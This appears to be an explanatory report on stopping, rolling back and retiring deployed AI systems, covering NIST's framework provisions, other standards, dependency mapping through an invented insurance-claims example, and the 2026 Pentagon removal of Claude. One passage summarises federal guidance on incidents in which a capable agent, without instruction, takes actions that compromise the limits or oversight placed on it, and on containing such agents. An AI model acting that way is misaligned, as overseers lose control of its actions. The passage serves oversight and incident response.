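# Safely decommissioning, disengaging and rolling back AI systems already in operation

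## What NIST asks for when an AI system has to be stopped

Many organizations use AI systems for ordinary work, such as flagging suspicious payments, ranking job applicants and deciding insurance claims. An AI system includes the model and the data feeds, prompts, thresholds, software and people that turn the model's output into a decision or an action. The organization will eventually have to stop the system, which may have begun to do harm, become worse after an update, lost its supplier's support for the model, or simply grown old. By then people and other software rely on it, so stopping it carelessly can also cause harm.

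In an invented case, the claims example, an insurer has a model that decides 4,200 claims a day. Its 40 trained reserve staff can each decide 35 claims a day by hand, which comes to 1,400, a third of the load. If the model starts refusing valid claims, the insurer will want to stop it at once, but simply switching it off would leave 2,800 claims a day undecided. The insurer can do better than that, but only if it has prepared.

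The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, offers general guidance on preparing to stop an AI system. It released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### The framework and its provisions on stopping

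NIST wrote the AI RMF for organizations of any size in any sector, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Much of the framework's vagueness comes from that breadth. Its practical part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern (policies, roles and culture), map (the system's context and possible impacts), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (acting on the risks). These are divided into 72 numbered provisions, which NIST calls subcategories. Most of them describe an outcome and let the organization decide how to achieve it. NIST says that the actions are not a checklist and that some organizations may choose to apply only some of the provisions.

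Two of the 72 subcategories in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deal directly with stopping an AI system. Under GOVERN 1.7, an organization should have procedures for retiring its AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organization less trustworthy. Under MANAGE 2.4, it should have mechanisms, in place and in use, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that show "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use". Responsibility for doing so should be assigned and understood.

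GOVERN 1.7 concerns a standing retirement policy, which the organization writes before any system needs retiring and which applies even to a system that has always worked well. MANAGE 2.4 applies when a system misbehaves, and concerns working equipment and people: a switch, a way to bypass the model, and someone who knows that using them is their job. An insurer could satisfy GOVERN 1.7 but have no way to stop a model that starts refusing valid claims, or satisfy MANAGE 2.4 but have no policy for what happens to years of decision records after the model is switched off.

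MANAGE 4.1 also lists decommissioning among the things that a plan for monitoring a live system should include, along with appeal and override, incident response, recovery and change management. So in practice, whoever monitors the system needs a way to have it decommissioned.

The framework's most direct statement on stopping AI systems, which is outside its numbered provisions, is that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley for developers of large models, quotes this statement in full. The guide includes MANAGE 2.4 in its list of minimum steps for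 developers, but not GOVERN 1.7. That omission fits the guide's focus on severe risks, but it lets developers leave retirement until later.

### The Playbook on retiring a system

NIST publishes the Playbook, an online companion to the framework that lists suggested actions for each provision. These are also voluntary, and NIST says organizations can use as many or as few as suit them.

NIST's *Govern* begins its advice on GOVERN 1.7 by warning that "irregular or indiscriminate" termination or deletion of models or AI systems may be inappropriate and may increase the organization's risk. Regulations may still apply to a system after it stops, and a later security or legal investigation may involve it. The warning is sensible, because if the insurer deletes its model on the day it discovers the wrongful refusals, nobody can rerun a disputed claim to find out what went wrong.

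NIST then lists what a decommissioning policy typically covers:

- the concerns of users and communities, and risks to the organization's reputation
- business continuity and financial risks
- dependencies, meaning the upstream systems that feed the AI system and the downstream ones that use its output
- regulatory requirements, such as rules on retaining data
- possible legal, regulatory, security or forensic investigations in the future
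- migration to a replacement system, where there is one

The policy should also specify where the organization stores retired models and for how long. They may stay in the same inventory as active models for a set period. The policy also covers anything else someone would need to understand or run the retired system, and NIST's examples include past predictions, explanations, intermediate data, usernames and passwords. NIST does not discuss how this conflicts with security, since an attacker could use working credentials to get into a system that nobody monitors.

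One question in the same part of the Playbook concerns stopping an AI system more than retiring it. NIST suggests that organizations document who will receive concerns about a system and whether those people have authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". People without that authority can only pass a concern along, so it helps to know whether they have it before one arrives.

Much of the further reading NIST lists for the two provisions comes from ordinary information technology. It includes a 2011 guide from the Bureau of Land Management on decommissioning information systems and a planning page from the General Services Administration, the US government's procurement and property agency. This suggests that NIST had little AI-specific material to draw on. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, is an exception. It examines the effects of an algorithm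 that persist after it is removed.

### The Playbook on stopping a misbehaving system

The advice on MANAGE 2.4, in NIST's *Manage*, starts by narrowing the trigger. Performance inconsistent with intended use does not always raise risk or lead to harm, so a deviation is not in itself a reason to stop. When harm does arise, NIST writes, it may be necessary to bypass, disengage or deactivate a model, a component or the entire system. It gives five situations as examples:

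1. The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
2. The risks that the organization detects or identifies exceed its tolerance thresholds.
3. Adequate mitigation is beyond the organization's capacity.
4. The feasible mitigations would not meet regulations, laws, norms or standards.
5. Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and the organization cannot find or carry out a feasible mitigation in time.

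Three of these five situations depend on whether a fix is available. They imply that an organization should try to mitigate first and stop the system when mitigation fails, is unlawful or would come too late. That is reasonable when a problem develops slowly but risky when it develops quickly, because the system keeps making decisions while the organization establishes that it has no fix, which can take a long time. Only the fifth situation mentions time. The second is probably the most useful to the insurer, because it permits a stop as soon as wrongful refusals pass a limit, whether or not anyone knows how to repair the model. But it works only if the insurer has set the limit beforehand.

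Organizations need standard protocols for safely taking a system out of operation, temporarily or permanently, while minimizing disruption and downstream harm. These protocols may involve redundant or backup systems. NIST treats the thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a component as part of continual monitoring. Most of its suggested actions follow a rough chronological order, although NIST does not number them.

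Under NIST's guidance, an organization regularly reviews its bypass procedures, its backup plans and the thresholds that trigger them before anything goes wrong. It also works out what effects a stop would have upstream and downstream. When it stops the system, it preserves material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Afterwards, it looks for the root cause and reviews how well its own process worked. It retires but keeps any component it cannot update well enough to use again, and sets criteria for redeploying the ones it can.

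Elsewhere on the same page, under MANAGE 2.3 (previously unknown risks), MANAGE 3.1 (third-party systems) and MANAGE 4.1, NIST suggests only that organizations decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerances. Taken literally, this would mean permanently retiring a system after a single breach. The fuller advice under MANAGE 2.4, which allows for temporary and partial stops, seems a better guide to what NIST intended.

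### Five ways to stop

Part of the trouble is that NIST uses its terms loosely. It explains "supersede" as bypassing, joins "deactivating" and "decommissioning" with a slash, and at one point refers to decommissioning that may be temporary. Anyone told to "take the system down" needs more precise terms, so the table separates five actions. The first four use NIST's own words, but the fifth, rollback, appears neither in the two provisions nor in the Playbook's advice on them.

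| Action | What it means | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Supersede | Bypass the system so that something else makes the decision | The insurer sends the claims to a set of fixed rules. The model may go on scoring claims, but nobody acts on the scores. |
| Disengage | Cut the system off from the decisions or actions it affects, wholly or for some cases, while it may keep running | The insurer lets the model's approvals through but holds back its refusals, which wait for the reserve staff. |
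| Deactivate | Stop the system running, for a time or permanently | The insurer shuts the model down. It produces no scores, and any other team that used them loses them too. |
| Decommission | Retire the system permanently through a planned process that covers users, dependencies, access and records | The insurer moves all claims to a replacement, tells staff and customers, closes the old system's access and files its records. |
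| Roll back | Return the live system to an earlier version | The insurer restores the previous version of the model, which goes on deciding 4,200 claims a day. |

Superseding and disengaging are easy to confuse, and a single change can do both. When an organization supersedes a system, it has something else ready to make the decisions, whereas only disengaging the system leaves work that somebody must take over. In the claims example, the reserve staff will be unable to keep up if the insurer holds back more than 1,400 claims a day.

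Deactivation cuts off every downstream user at once, including those nobody remembered, but it gives more certainty that the model has stopped acting. A disengaged model that is still running may affect the outside world through a connection the engineers missed. Deactivation does not complete decommissioning. If the insurer turns the model off but leaves its accounts open and its records unsorted, it has a dormant system with all the risks that GOVERN 1.7 is meant to prevent.

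Unlike decommissioning and disengagement, rollback leaves an AI system making the decisions and stops only one version of it. This helps when a recent change introduced the fault, but not when the older version has the same fault. The insurer might well disengage the refusals at noon, roll back overnight, and decommission the whole system the following year when a replacement is ready.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

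On July 26, 2024, NIST released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement to the AI RMF for systems that generate text, images and other content. It follows the AI RMF's numbering and adds suggested actions to many of the provisions.

Under GOVERN 1.7, NIST says an organization should have protocols that ensure it can deactivate a generative AI system when necessary. When decommissioning one, the organization should consider data retention requirements, data security (including leaks after decommissioning), dependencies among data, connected devices and other AI systems, any use of open-source data or models, and users' "emotional entanglement" with what the system does.

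That last factor has no equivalent in the 2023 advice. It concerns people who have come to treat a chatbot as a friend or confidant and may feel its withdrawal as a loss. A company that runs a companion app has to consider this, though the insurer can ignore it. The Profile doesn't explain how to measure the attachment or ease the end of it. The same phrase appears in the Profile's advice on sorting systems into risk tiers, which lists it among the psychological impacts to consider. That advice is reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, a third-party catalogue of security controls. An organization that follows the Profile should therefore know about the attachment long before it considers retiring the system.

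Under MANAGE 2.4 the Profile has four suggestions, and they are more practical:

- Keep a communication plan for deactivation or disengagement that covers the reasons, workarounds, removal of user access, alternative processes and contacts.
- Keep a procedure for escalating incidents to the organization's risk management authority when they meet specific criteria for deactivation or disengagement.
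- Keep a procedure for fixing the problems that set off an incident response, and give those affected a timeline for the fix.
- Set specific criteria that warrant deactivation, in line with the organization's risk tolerance, and review them regularly.

The escalation procedure may apply to one context of use or to the whole system. The distinction matters especially for generative models, since one model often has many uses. A company might stop its model from answering medical questions but keep using it to draft emails.

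### What NIST leaves open

In these texts, NIST wants organizations to have thresholds for stopping an AI system, but it suggests no values, even as examples. It also sets no time limit for deciding to stop a system or for carrying out that decision. The closest provision is MEASURE 2.6, on safety testing, in NIST's Core, under which safety metrics should reflect response times for system failures. NIST leaves each organization to decide how short those times should be.

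Neither provision calls for a rehearsal. In the Playbook, NIST asks organizations to "review" bypass procedures, which a committee can do by reading a document. Under a different provision, GOVERN 1.2, NIST does suggest that organizations test their incident response plans. A careful reader could take that to include a practice stop, but that interpretation would be easy to miss.

The most serious gap is probably that the Playbook's follow-up work includes no check that the system's decisions have stopped. It covers why the event happened and how the process went. If the insurer disengages its model, refusals already in a queue may still go out as letters the next morning, and a regional office may be running its own copy.

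NIST can reasonably decline to set a single limit, because its framework is voluntary and covers every sector, and a limit that suits an insurer would make no sense for a hospital or a chatbot. But conformity with MANAGE 2.4 is therefore weak evidence that an organization can stop a system safely. An insurer that has timed its stop and traced every outgoing letter can claim to meet the provision, and so can one with only a contact list and an untested switch. Anyone judging the work has to ask for the evidence separately. The provisions also don't specify which person should be responsible, and they give no outside body the legal power to order a stop.

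### Australia's standard and ISO/IEC 42001

The *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), from the Digital Transformation Agency, covers retirement more concretely. It gives federal agencies numbered statements, each with criteria that they either "must" or "should" meet. Statements 40 to 42 cover decommissioning, and agencies must meet all seven of the criteria in them.

Statement 40 covers planning. The agency defines which components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why. It analyzes the impact on its operations, stakeholders and legal obligations to find the dependencies and the alternatives it needs to keep the service going. It also tells employees, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects. Statement 41 covers the shutdown, in which the agency keeps the compliance records, disables the resources dedicated to the system, then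 wipes or repurposes the equipment and ends the cloud services so that no data remains on them. Statement 42 covers the final documentation and a report to stakeholders.

These steps are in a usable order, and an auditor can check the result of at least one of them by finding out whether data remains on a cloud service. NIST's guidance under GOVERN 1.7 is less definite. An addendum extends Statement 41 to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* also requires an agency to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources.

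The Australian counterpart to MANAGE 2.4 is more scattered, with rollback covered in two statements. Under Statement 25, agencies "must" use version control for models, and the explanatory text tells them to set up options for going back to earlier models. In Statement 36, which is only a "should", the Digital Transformation Agency recommends automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures that agencies have defined in advance. For other failures, a person decides what to do. Testing is stricter than under NIST's provisions, since agencies must test before deployment that human oversight and control work. Like NIST, the Digital Transformation Agency gives no time limits. The word "must" is also weaker than it appears, because the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only encouraged agencies to begin applying the standard when it announced it.

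ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, matters for a different reason: organizations can obtain certification against it, and may offer the certificate as evidence of good practice. A table from NIST matches the AI RMF's provisions to clauses in the final draft of that standard. For GOVERN 1.7 it gives a single clause, B.6.2.6, on the operation and monitoring of AI systems. For MANAGE 2.4 it gives four:

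- B.9.4, on the intended use of the system
- B.8.2, on system documentation and information for users
- B.6.2.7, on technical documentation
- B.6.1.3, on processes for responsible design and development

MANAGE 4.1 shares clause B.6.2.6 with GOVERN 1.7 and also maps to clauses on external reporting, customers and internal audit.

None of these titles mentions stopping or retiring anything, and the table also assigns B.6.2.6 to more than a dozen other provisions, so the match is loose. A certificate may cover good stopping procedures, but a customer or regulator who cares about them should ask to see them.

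### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above its online copy of the framework. GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4 mention none of these subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change them, though a wider rewrite could still reword or renumber them. No revised draft had appeared by December 2, 2026, so the 2023 wording of both provisions stands for now. NIST says it will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework.

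Newer federal advice on shutting systems down is meant for a narrower audience. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), came out in October 2026. The term "super intelligence" here largely reflects official vocabulary, since NIST's general topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

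The ten practices are voluntary and are meant for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. They cover incidents in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight imposed on it. The sixth practice is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. The seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume. MANAGE 2.4 includes no such check that the stop worked.

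## Finding what depends on the system

An insurer that switches off its claims model also cuts off everything that uses the model's output. Some uses are obvious, such as the program that prints decision letters. Others began when an engineer in another department needed a number quickly and took the model's score from a database. NIST wants a decommissioning policy to cover such dependencies, but leaves each organization to work out how to find them.

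Engineers should find out what depends on a system before there is any reason to stop it. Once the model has begun refusing valid claims, it will keep refusing them while engineers trace its users. If they already have a record of what depends on the model, they can choose between superseding, disengaging, deactivating and rolling back with some idea of what each would break.

### How teams lose track of a model's users

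The usual starting point is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They consider a model whose predictions are available to other teams, either through live requests or through files and logs. Without access controls, other systems can start using those predictions as input without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Sculley and colleagues call these systems "undeclared consumers" and note that software engineers already knew the problem as visibility debt.

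This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Engineers working to a deadline use the most convenient signal available, and a column of ready-made scores is very convenient. The problems come later, when a change to the model alters other systems in ways the model's owners neither intended nor understand, and stopping the model is a bigger change than most.

In ordinary code, compilers and linkers can trace which pieces of code call which others, so an engineer who deletes a function soon finds out what was using it. Tools that do the same for data are much rarer. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers but leaves the old ones in the system to ease the transition. A model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which seems harmless, and the model goes wrong.

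Models also become entangled with one another. When a model learns from several inputs, the weight it gives to each depends on all the others, so changing or removing one input can change the best weights for the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An engineer therefore can't simply delete the claims score from another model that uses it. That model learned its other weights with the score present, so it probably needs retraining.

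A related pattern, the correction cascade, is easy to create by accident. A team that has a model for one problem needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second, smaller model to adjust the first model's output. Suppose the insurer's storm-damage team did this because the claims model was too strict about roofs. If the insurer stops the claims model, the storm model has no output to adjust. Rolling back to an earlier version keeps decisions coming but can still cause errors downstream. If that version was less strict about roofs, the storm model goes on correcting an error that is no longer there and approves too much.

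Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure how common these problems are, so an insurer can't use their paper to estimate how many forgotten consumers it has. The mechanism is still convincing, because it requires only a table that other teams can read and an engineer too busy to tell its owner they are using it.

### Building the map

The system inventory is the natural place to start. A good entry lists the model's owner and version, where it runs, its inputs and which teams have said they use it. It's best to treat the entry as a first draft, because it contains only what people declared and the aim is to find the dependencies they left out.

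The next source is the access log, which records each request to the model and the credential that came with it. (A credential is the key or account that lets a program in.) Engineers can group a log by credential, count the calls, note the date of the latest one and then put a person's name beside each. The credentials that nobody will own up to deserve the most attention. Several things can make a log misleading:

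- Two or more programs may share a credential, so that one line in the list hides several consumers.
- Requests may pass through a gateway, in which case the log shows the gateway and the engineers have to look in the gateway's own log for the original caller.
- Some programs run only at the end of the month, quarter or year. Thirty days of logs will miss an annual report to the regulator.

Giving every caller a separate credential solves the first problem and also lets the insurer cut off one caller at a time. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service-level agreements to prevent undeclared consumers.

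Programs that read a stored copy of the system's output don't appear in its access logs. If the claims model writes its scores to a database, a program can use them for years without sending the model a request. To find these programs, engineers list every table, file and message queue that receives the scores, check the database's query logs to see which accounts read them, and search the organization's code and scheduled jobs for the names of the relevant columns. Then they repeat the search for each copy, because a nightly job may have copied the scores to a data warehouse where other people have been exporting them to spreadsheets.

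When a model is turned off, a program that reads its stored scores from a table may keep running on old scores or blanks. Live calls to the model return an error instead, which somebody usually notices.

Other models need a separate check because they can depend on the output in two ways. A model may take the score as an input every time it runs, and it may also have learned from old scores during training. The second dependency remains after the claims model is stopped, so a model that learned from its wrongful refusals may go on reproducing them. To find these cases, the insurer has to check what went into its training data sets as well as what its programs read each night. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool in which engineers annotate data sources and model inputs so that automated checks can resolve the whole tree of dependencies. They say such tooling makes migration and deletion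 much safer, though it only helps an organization that adopted it before the dependencies multiplied.

Logs don't show what people do with the output. A supervisor may use yesterday's refusals to decide each morning how many staff to put on complaints, and call center staff may read the model's reason codes aloud to customers. Finding these routines requires visiting the teams and asking what they would do tomorrow if the field on their screen were blank. Junior staff are worth asking because they often have workarounds that their managers have never seen. The answers may also show that people who once judged claims unaided have lost the skill.

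The map should also cover upstream data feeds, scanning services and suppliers. Shutting down the model doesn't stop them, so they may keep sending customers' documents to a system that nobody monitors, and charging for it.

### A map for the claims example

For the insurer, the result might look like this.

| Dependency | How it is connected | Where the insurer finds it | If the model stops running |
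|---|---|---|---|
| Letter service | Requests each decision live | Inventory | New letters stop, but those already in the queue still go out |
| Payments system | Collects a file of approvals every night | Inventory | Customers with valid claims wait for their money |
| Storm-damage model | Adjusts the claims model's output, using another team's credential | Access log, after a conversation about who shares the credential | It returns errors |
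| Fraud model | Reads stored scores every night, and learned from two years of them | Database query log | It runs normally and misses fraud |
| Finance team | Exports scores at month-end to estimate future payouts | Query log covering a month-end | It may use last month's scores without noticing |
| Call center | Reads reason codes to customers | Visit to the team | Staff can't explain new decisions |
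| Scanning supplier (upstream) | Sends the text of customers' documents | Contracts and list of data feeds | It keeps sending documents, and bills for them |

The fraud model is easy to miss, because the engineer who built it has left and the claims team never knew about it. Suppose a high claims score means that the claims model found many reasons to refuse, and the fraud model has learned that high scores often go with fraud. When the claims model stops, new claims arrive with no score, and the nightly job replaces the blank with zero, as many such jobs do. The fraud model then scores every new claim as unusually low risk and sends investigators fewer alerts. The 40 reserve staff, who are now working through 1,400 claims a day by hand, assume that something else is checking for fraud.

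With the map, the insurer has better options. If the claims model's scores are sound, the insurer can supersede the model but leave it running so that the fraud model still receives them. If the scores are faulty, the fraud model has already been taking in bad data, and the insurer should pause it or send more claims to human investigators until it can retrain the fraud model without those scores. For a planned retirement, it makes sense to move the finance team, the storm-damage model and the fraud model to other sources before stopping the claims model.

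### Switching the service off to see who notices

Records will not reveal every dependency, so some engineers also turn a service off for a short time and wait for complaints. This is informally called a scream test.

The considerate version of the test is an announced outage. The team gives the date and hour in advance, keeps the outage short, has a way to restore the service at once, and has someone ready to answer the phone. Announcing the outage gives most people time to prepare and does little to reduce what the test finds, because the owner of a forgotten consumer is unlikely to be on the mailing list and will still be surprised.

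It helps to work out beforehand how many claims an outage would delay. If the insurer's 4,200 claims arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, 525 will arrive during an hour without the model. The reserve staff can decide 175 of them in that hour, and the other 350 wait until the model comes back. That delay seems acceptable for finding the storm-damage model. A full day's outage would leave 2,800 claims waiting, and the insurer would want a better reason for it.

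A short outage can miss some dependencies. Programs that store recent answers may keep working, and programs that keep retrying may succeed when the service returns. Nightly and monthly jobs may not run during the outage, and some systems never report an error when data is missing. The fraud model, for example, reads the table at night and treats blanks as zeros, so an hour's outage would prompt no complaints. Engineers should therefore compare other systems' behavior before and after the test, including how many alerts they raise. They should also run a separate test in which the claims model keeps deciding claims but stops writing scores to the table.

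Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), recommends deliberate outages but also mentions a milder test, throttling some requests. The insurer could throttle a small share of requests or block one credential at a time. Blocking by credential would also show whose program has failed.

Google has used outages of this kind with Chubby, a lock service that helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by making sure that only one of them changes something at a time. The global version of Chubby, with copies in different places, failed so rarely that the owners of other services began to build on it as if it would never go down. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways users could see. So Google's engineers set an availability target and made sure that Chubby did not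 greatly exceed it. If unplanned failures had not brought availability below the target in a given quarter, the engineers took the service down on purpose. Teams that had added an unreasonable dependency on Chubby then found out soon after adding it.

A target of 99.99% availability over a 90-day quarter allows only about 13 minutes of outage, and a target of 99.9% allows a little over two hours. Google explains that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. Likewise, if a claims model has not been off for three years, staff in other departments have no reason to think it ever will be. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) adds that the systems relying on a service can be "only as available as the sum" of their dependencies.

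Chubby is a fairly favorable case, though, because Google ran both the service and the services that depended on it, and a missing lock usually causes an obvious failure. An AI system's users may belong to other companies, and the failure caused by a missing prediction may be hard to notice. Google's regular outages also discouraged new dependencies, whereas an insurer about to retire a model mostly needs to find existing ones. The insurer would probably need longer tests, including one that runs over a month-end.

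Some systems should never be tested this way while they are in use. A hospital can't turn off a model that warns of sepsis to find out which wards depend on it, because a patient could die. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, notes that for safety-critical systems the tolerance for risk is usually part of the basic definition of the service, so there may be no allowance for failure left to use on an experiment. A live test is also a bad idea when the effects are irreversible, when an outage could breach a legal deadline, when nobody has tried the fallback, or when the team isn't sure it can restart the system. Forgotten consumers are a particular worry, since the team can't judge the danger of cutting off a program it doesn't know exists. In these cases, engineers can replay recorded requests in a separate copy of the environment and remove the model there, or rely on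 logs and interviews and accept a less complete map of dependencies.

### How the US Defense Department removed Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to find and remove Anthropic's products across a very large organization and its contractors. The department used Anthropic's Claude models to analyze intelligence, among other things. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic asked for explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and that a San Francisco judge struck down one designation in August and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September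 25. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

By then the department relied heavily on Anthropic, and some senior officials had been late to notice. Anthropic had been the first AI company cleared for the department's classified networks, in late 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had described realizing the extent of the reliance as shocking. In September he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

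The official orders form a sequence of slipping dates. Most of them come from memos that Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes:

- **February 27:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban publicly and allowed six months, until August 27.
- **March 6:** Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave 180 days in a memo to senior leaders, which moved the date to September 2.
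- **April 2:** Davies signed a nearly identical memo with a fresh 180 days, ending on September 29.
- **May 21:** The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long.
- **July 9:** The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and report all use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1.

Breaking Defense infers from these dates that each level of the hierarchy needed time to draft its own plan. The July date is the most striking for dependency mapping, because these contractors had until August 1 to report what they used, more than five months after the ban and two months before the final deadline. Some had received an earlier notice, so they may have started sooner. Even so, much of the department's removal period went to finding out where the system was used.

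The inventory was hard to complete for the reasons Sculley and colleagues would predict, and also because the dependencies ran through several layers of companies. A contractor may use one firm's application, which relies on a second firm's service, which calls Claude, and the contractor may have no way to see this. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, said in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed a company from their whole supply chain. Some might struggle even to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic, he said, and he forecast a flurry of waiver requests.

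Under the March memo, only Davies could grant an exemption. It had to be for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit asking for it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. She also told officials to remove Anthropic's products first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. Starting with those systems makes sense if the supplier is the danger, but an organization worried about a botched removal would want to practice on something less important.

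Officials who gave their names that month described a transition that had barely begun. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. The Marine Corps had a simpler task, at least in one program. Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton on March 20 that the Corps would not be using Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

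Most of the detail about daily work comes from anonymous sources. In interviews that Air Force Times carried on March 19, two people familiar with Maven said that it used multiple prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of its software. An official said that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done before, such as searching large data sets. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. Those workflows added to what others were working to remove.

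Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of a federal agency, also anonymous, planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving quickly to another supplier and withdrawing in a way that would let them return. Waiting was not obviously foolish, since the courts could have reversed the ban, but it makes the pace of removal a poor measure of its difficulty.

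One anonymous contractor thought recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, a government contractor, said certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems in early June.

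By late summer, officials said most of the work was done. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% had "transitioned", that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru had given the same figure on August 26 in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. The figure may have stayed the same for two weeks because the last tenth was the hardest, or only because 90% was a round number. Michael did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users, requests or something else. Those percentages would differ, and none would account for dependencies that nobody had found.

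In October the department confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several anonymous sources in the BBC's report said that Claude had remained in use until the beginning of that month, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. They said it was part of the military's main intelligence and data system, a description that fits Maven. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug and play and are painful to remove once integrated.

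The October statement and the reports of use a few days earlier could both be true, since the last users may have stopped just before the announcement. Those reports are harder to reconcile with what Michael said in September about Maven. An exemption might explain the discrepancy, or a few workflows that still called Claude after the main model had changed. Michael or the BBC's sources may also have been wrong. Michael had an obvious interest in reporting success, and outsiders cannot question the anonymous sources. The department could settle the matter with the kind of record described above, listing each credential that reached Claude and the date of its last call.

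### Was the model the easy part?

When the ban was new, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* presented the view that changing the model takes minutes, while changing everything around it takes much longer. An anonymous source close to Palantir said that swapping models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. By that description, removing it should be fairly easy.

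Later events support the second half of this view better than the first. The department was testing replacements three months later, which suggests that the swap was not a matter of minutes. The source was presumably describing the technical step, once a new model has permission to run. Getting that permission is a separate process, and Kahn herself said that software changes in the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. An organization planning a removal should therefore allow time for the inventory first, and then for approval, rebuilding and retraining.

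Saunders's forecast of 12 to 18 months looks too long for Maven. If Michael's account is right, Palantir's work had moved within about six months of the ban, and probably sooner. If the BBC's sources are right, the move took longer than Michael said, but still much less than a year. The department may have hurried the approvals or treated the change as an update to a system it had already certified.

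There is less evidence about retraining. In March, an anonymous contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Neither gave measurements, and the models had changed in between. It would be more useful to know how long an analyst took to do the same task before and after the change, and how many mistakes got through.

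Kahn worried about those mistakes because people who have used one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong and which answers need a second look. After a swap, they keep checking for the old model's errors while the new one makes different ones, so she expected a slightly higher risk of overreliance at first. She thought the power users, who had built the most customized workflows, would be the most exposed. A software inventory would not show this dependency. The insurer would face the same problem if it replaced its claims model, because its staff would not yet know which of the new model's refusals to question.

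## Keeping the service running without the AI

A dependency map shows the insurer who will be affected when the claims model stops, but another 4,200 claims will still arrive the next morning. The fallback is whatever handles those claims in the model's place. It may be an earlier version of the model, a set of fixed rules, a second supplier's model or the 40 reserve staff. It may also be a safe halt, in which the insurer pauses claims decisions and tries to limit the harm from the delay.

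### Choosing a fallback

The five options differ in how much of the workload they can handle and how much they have in common with the system that failed.
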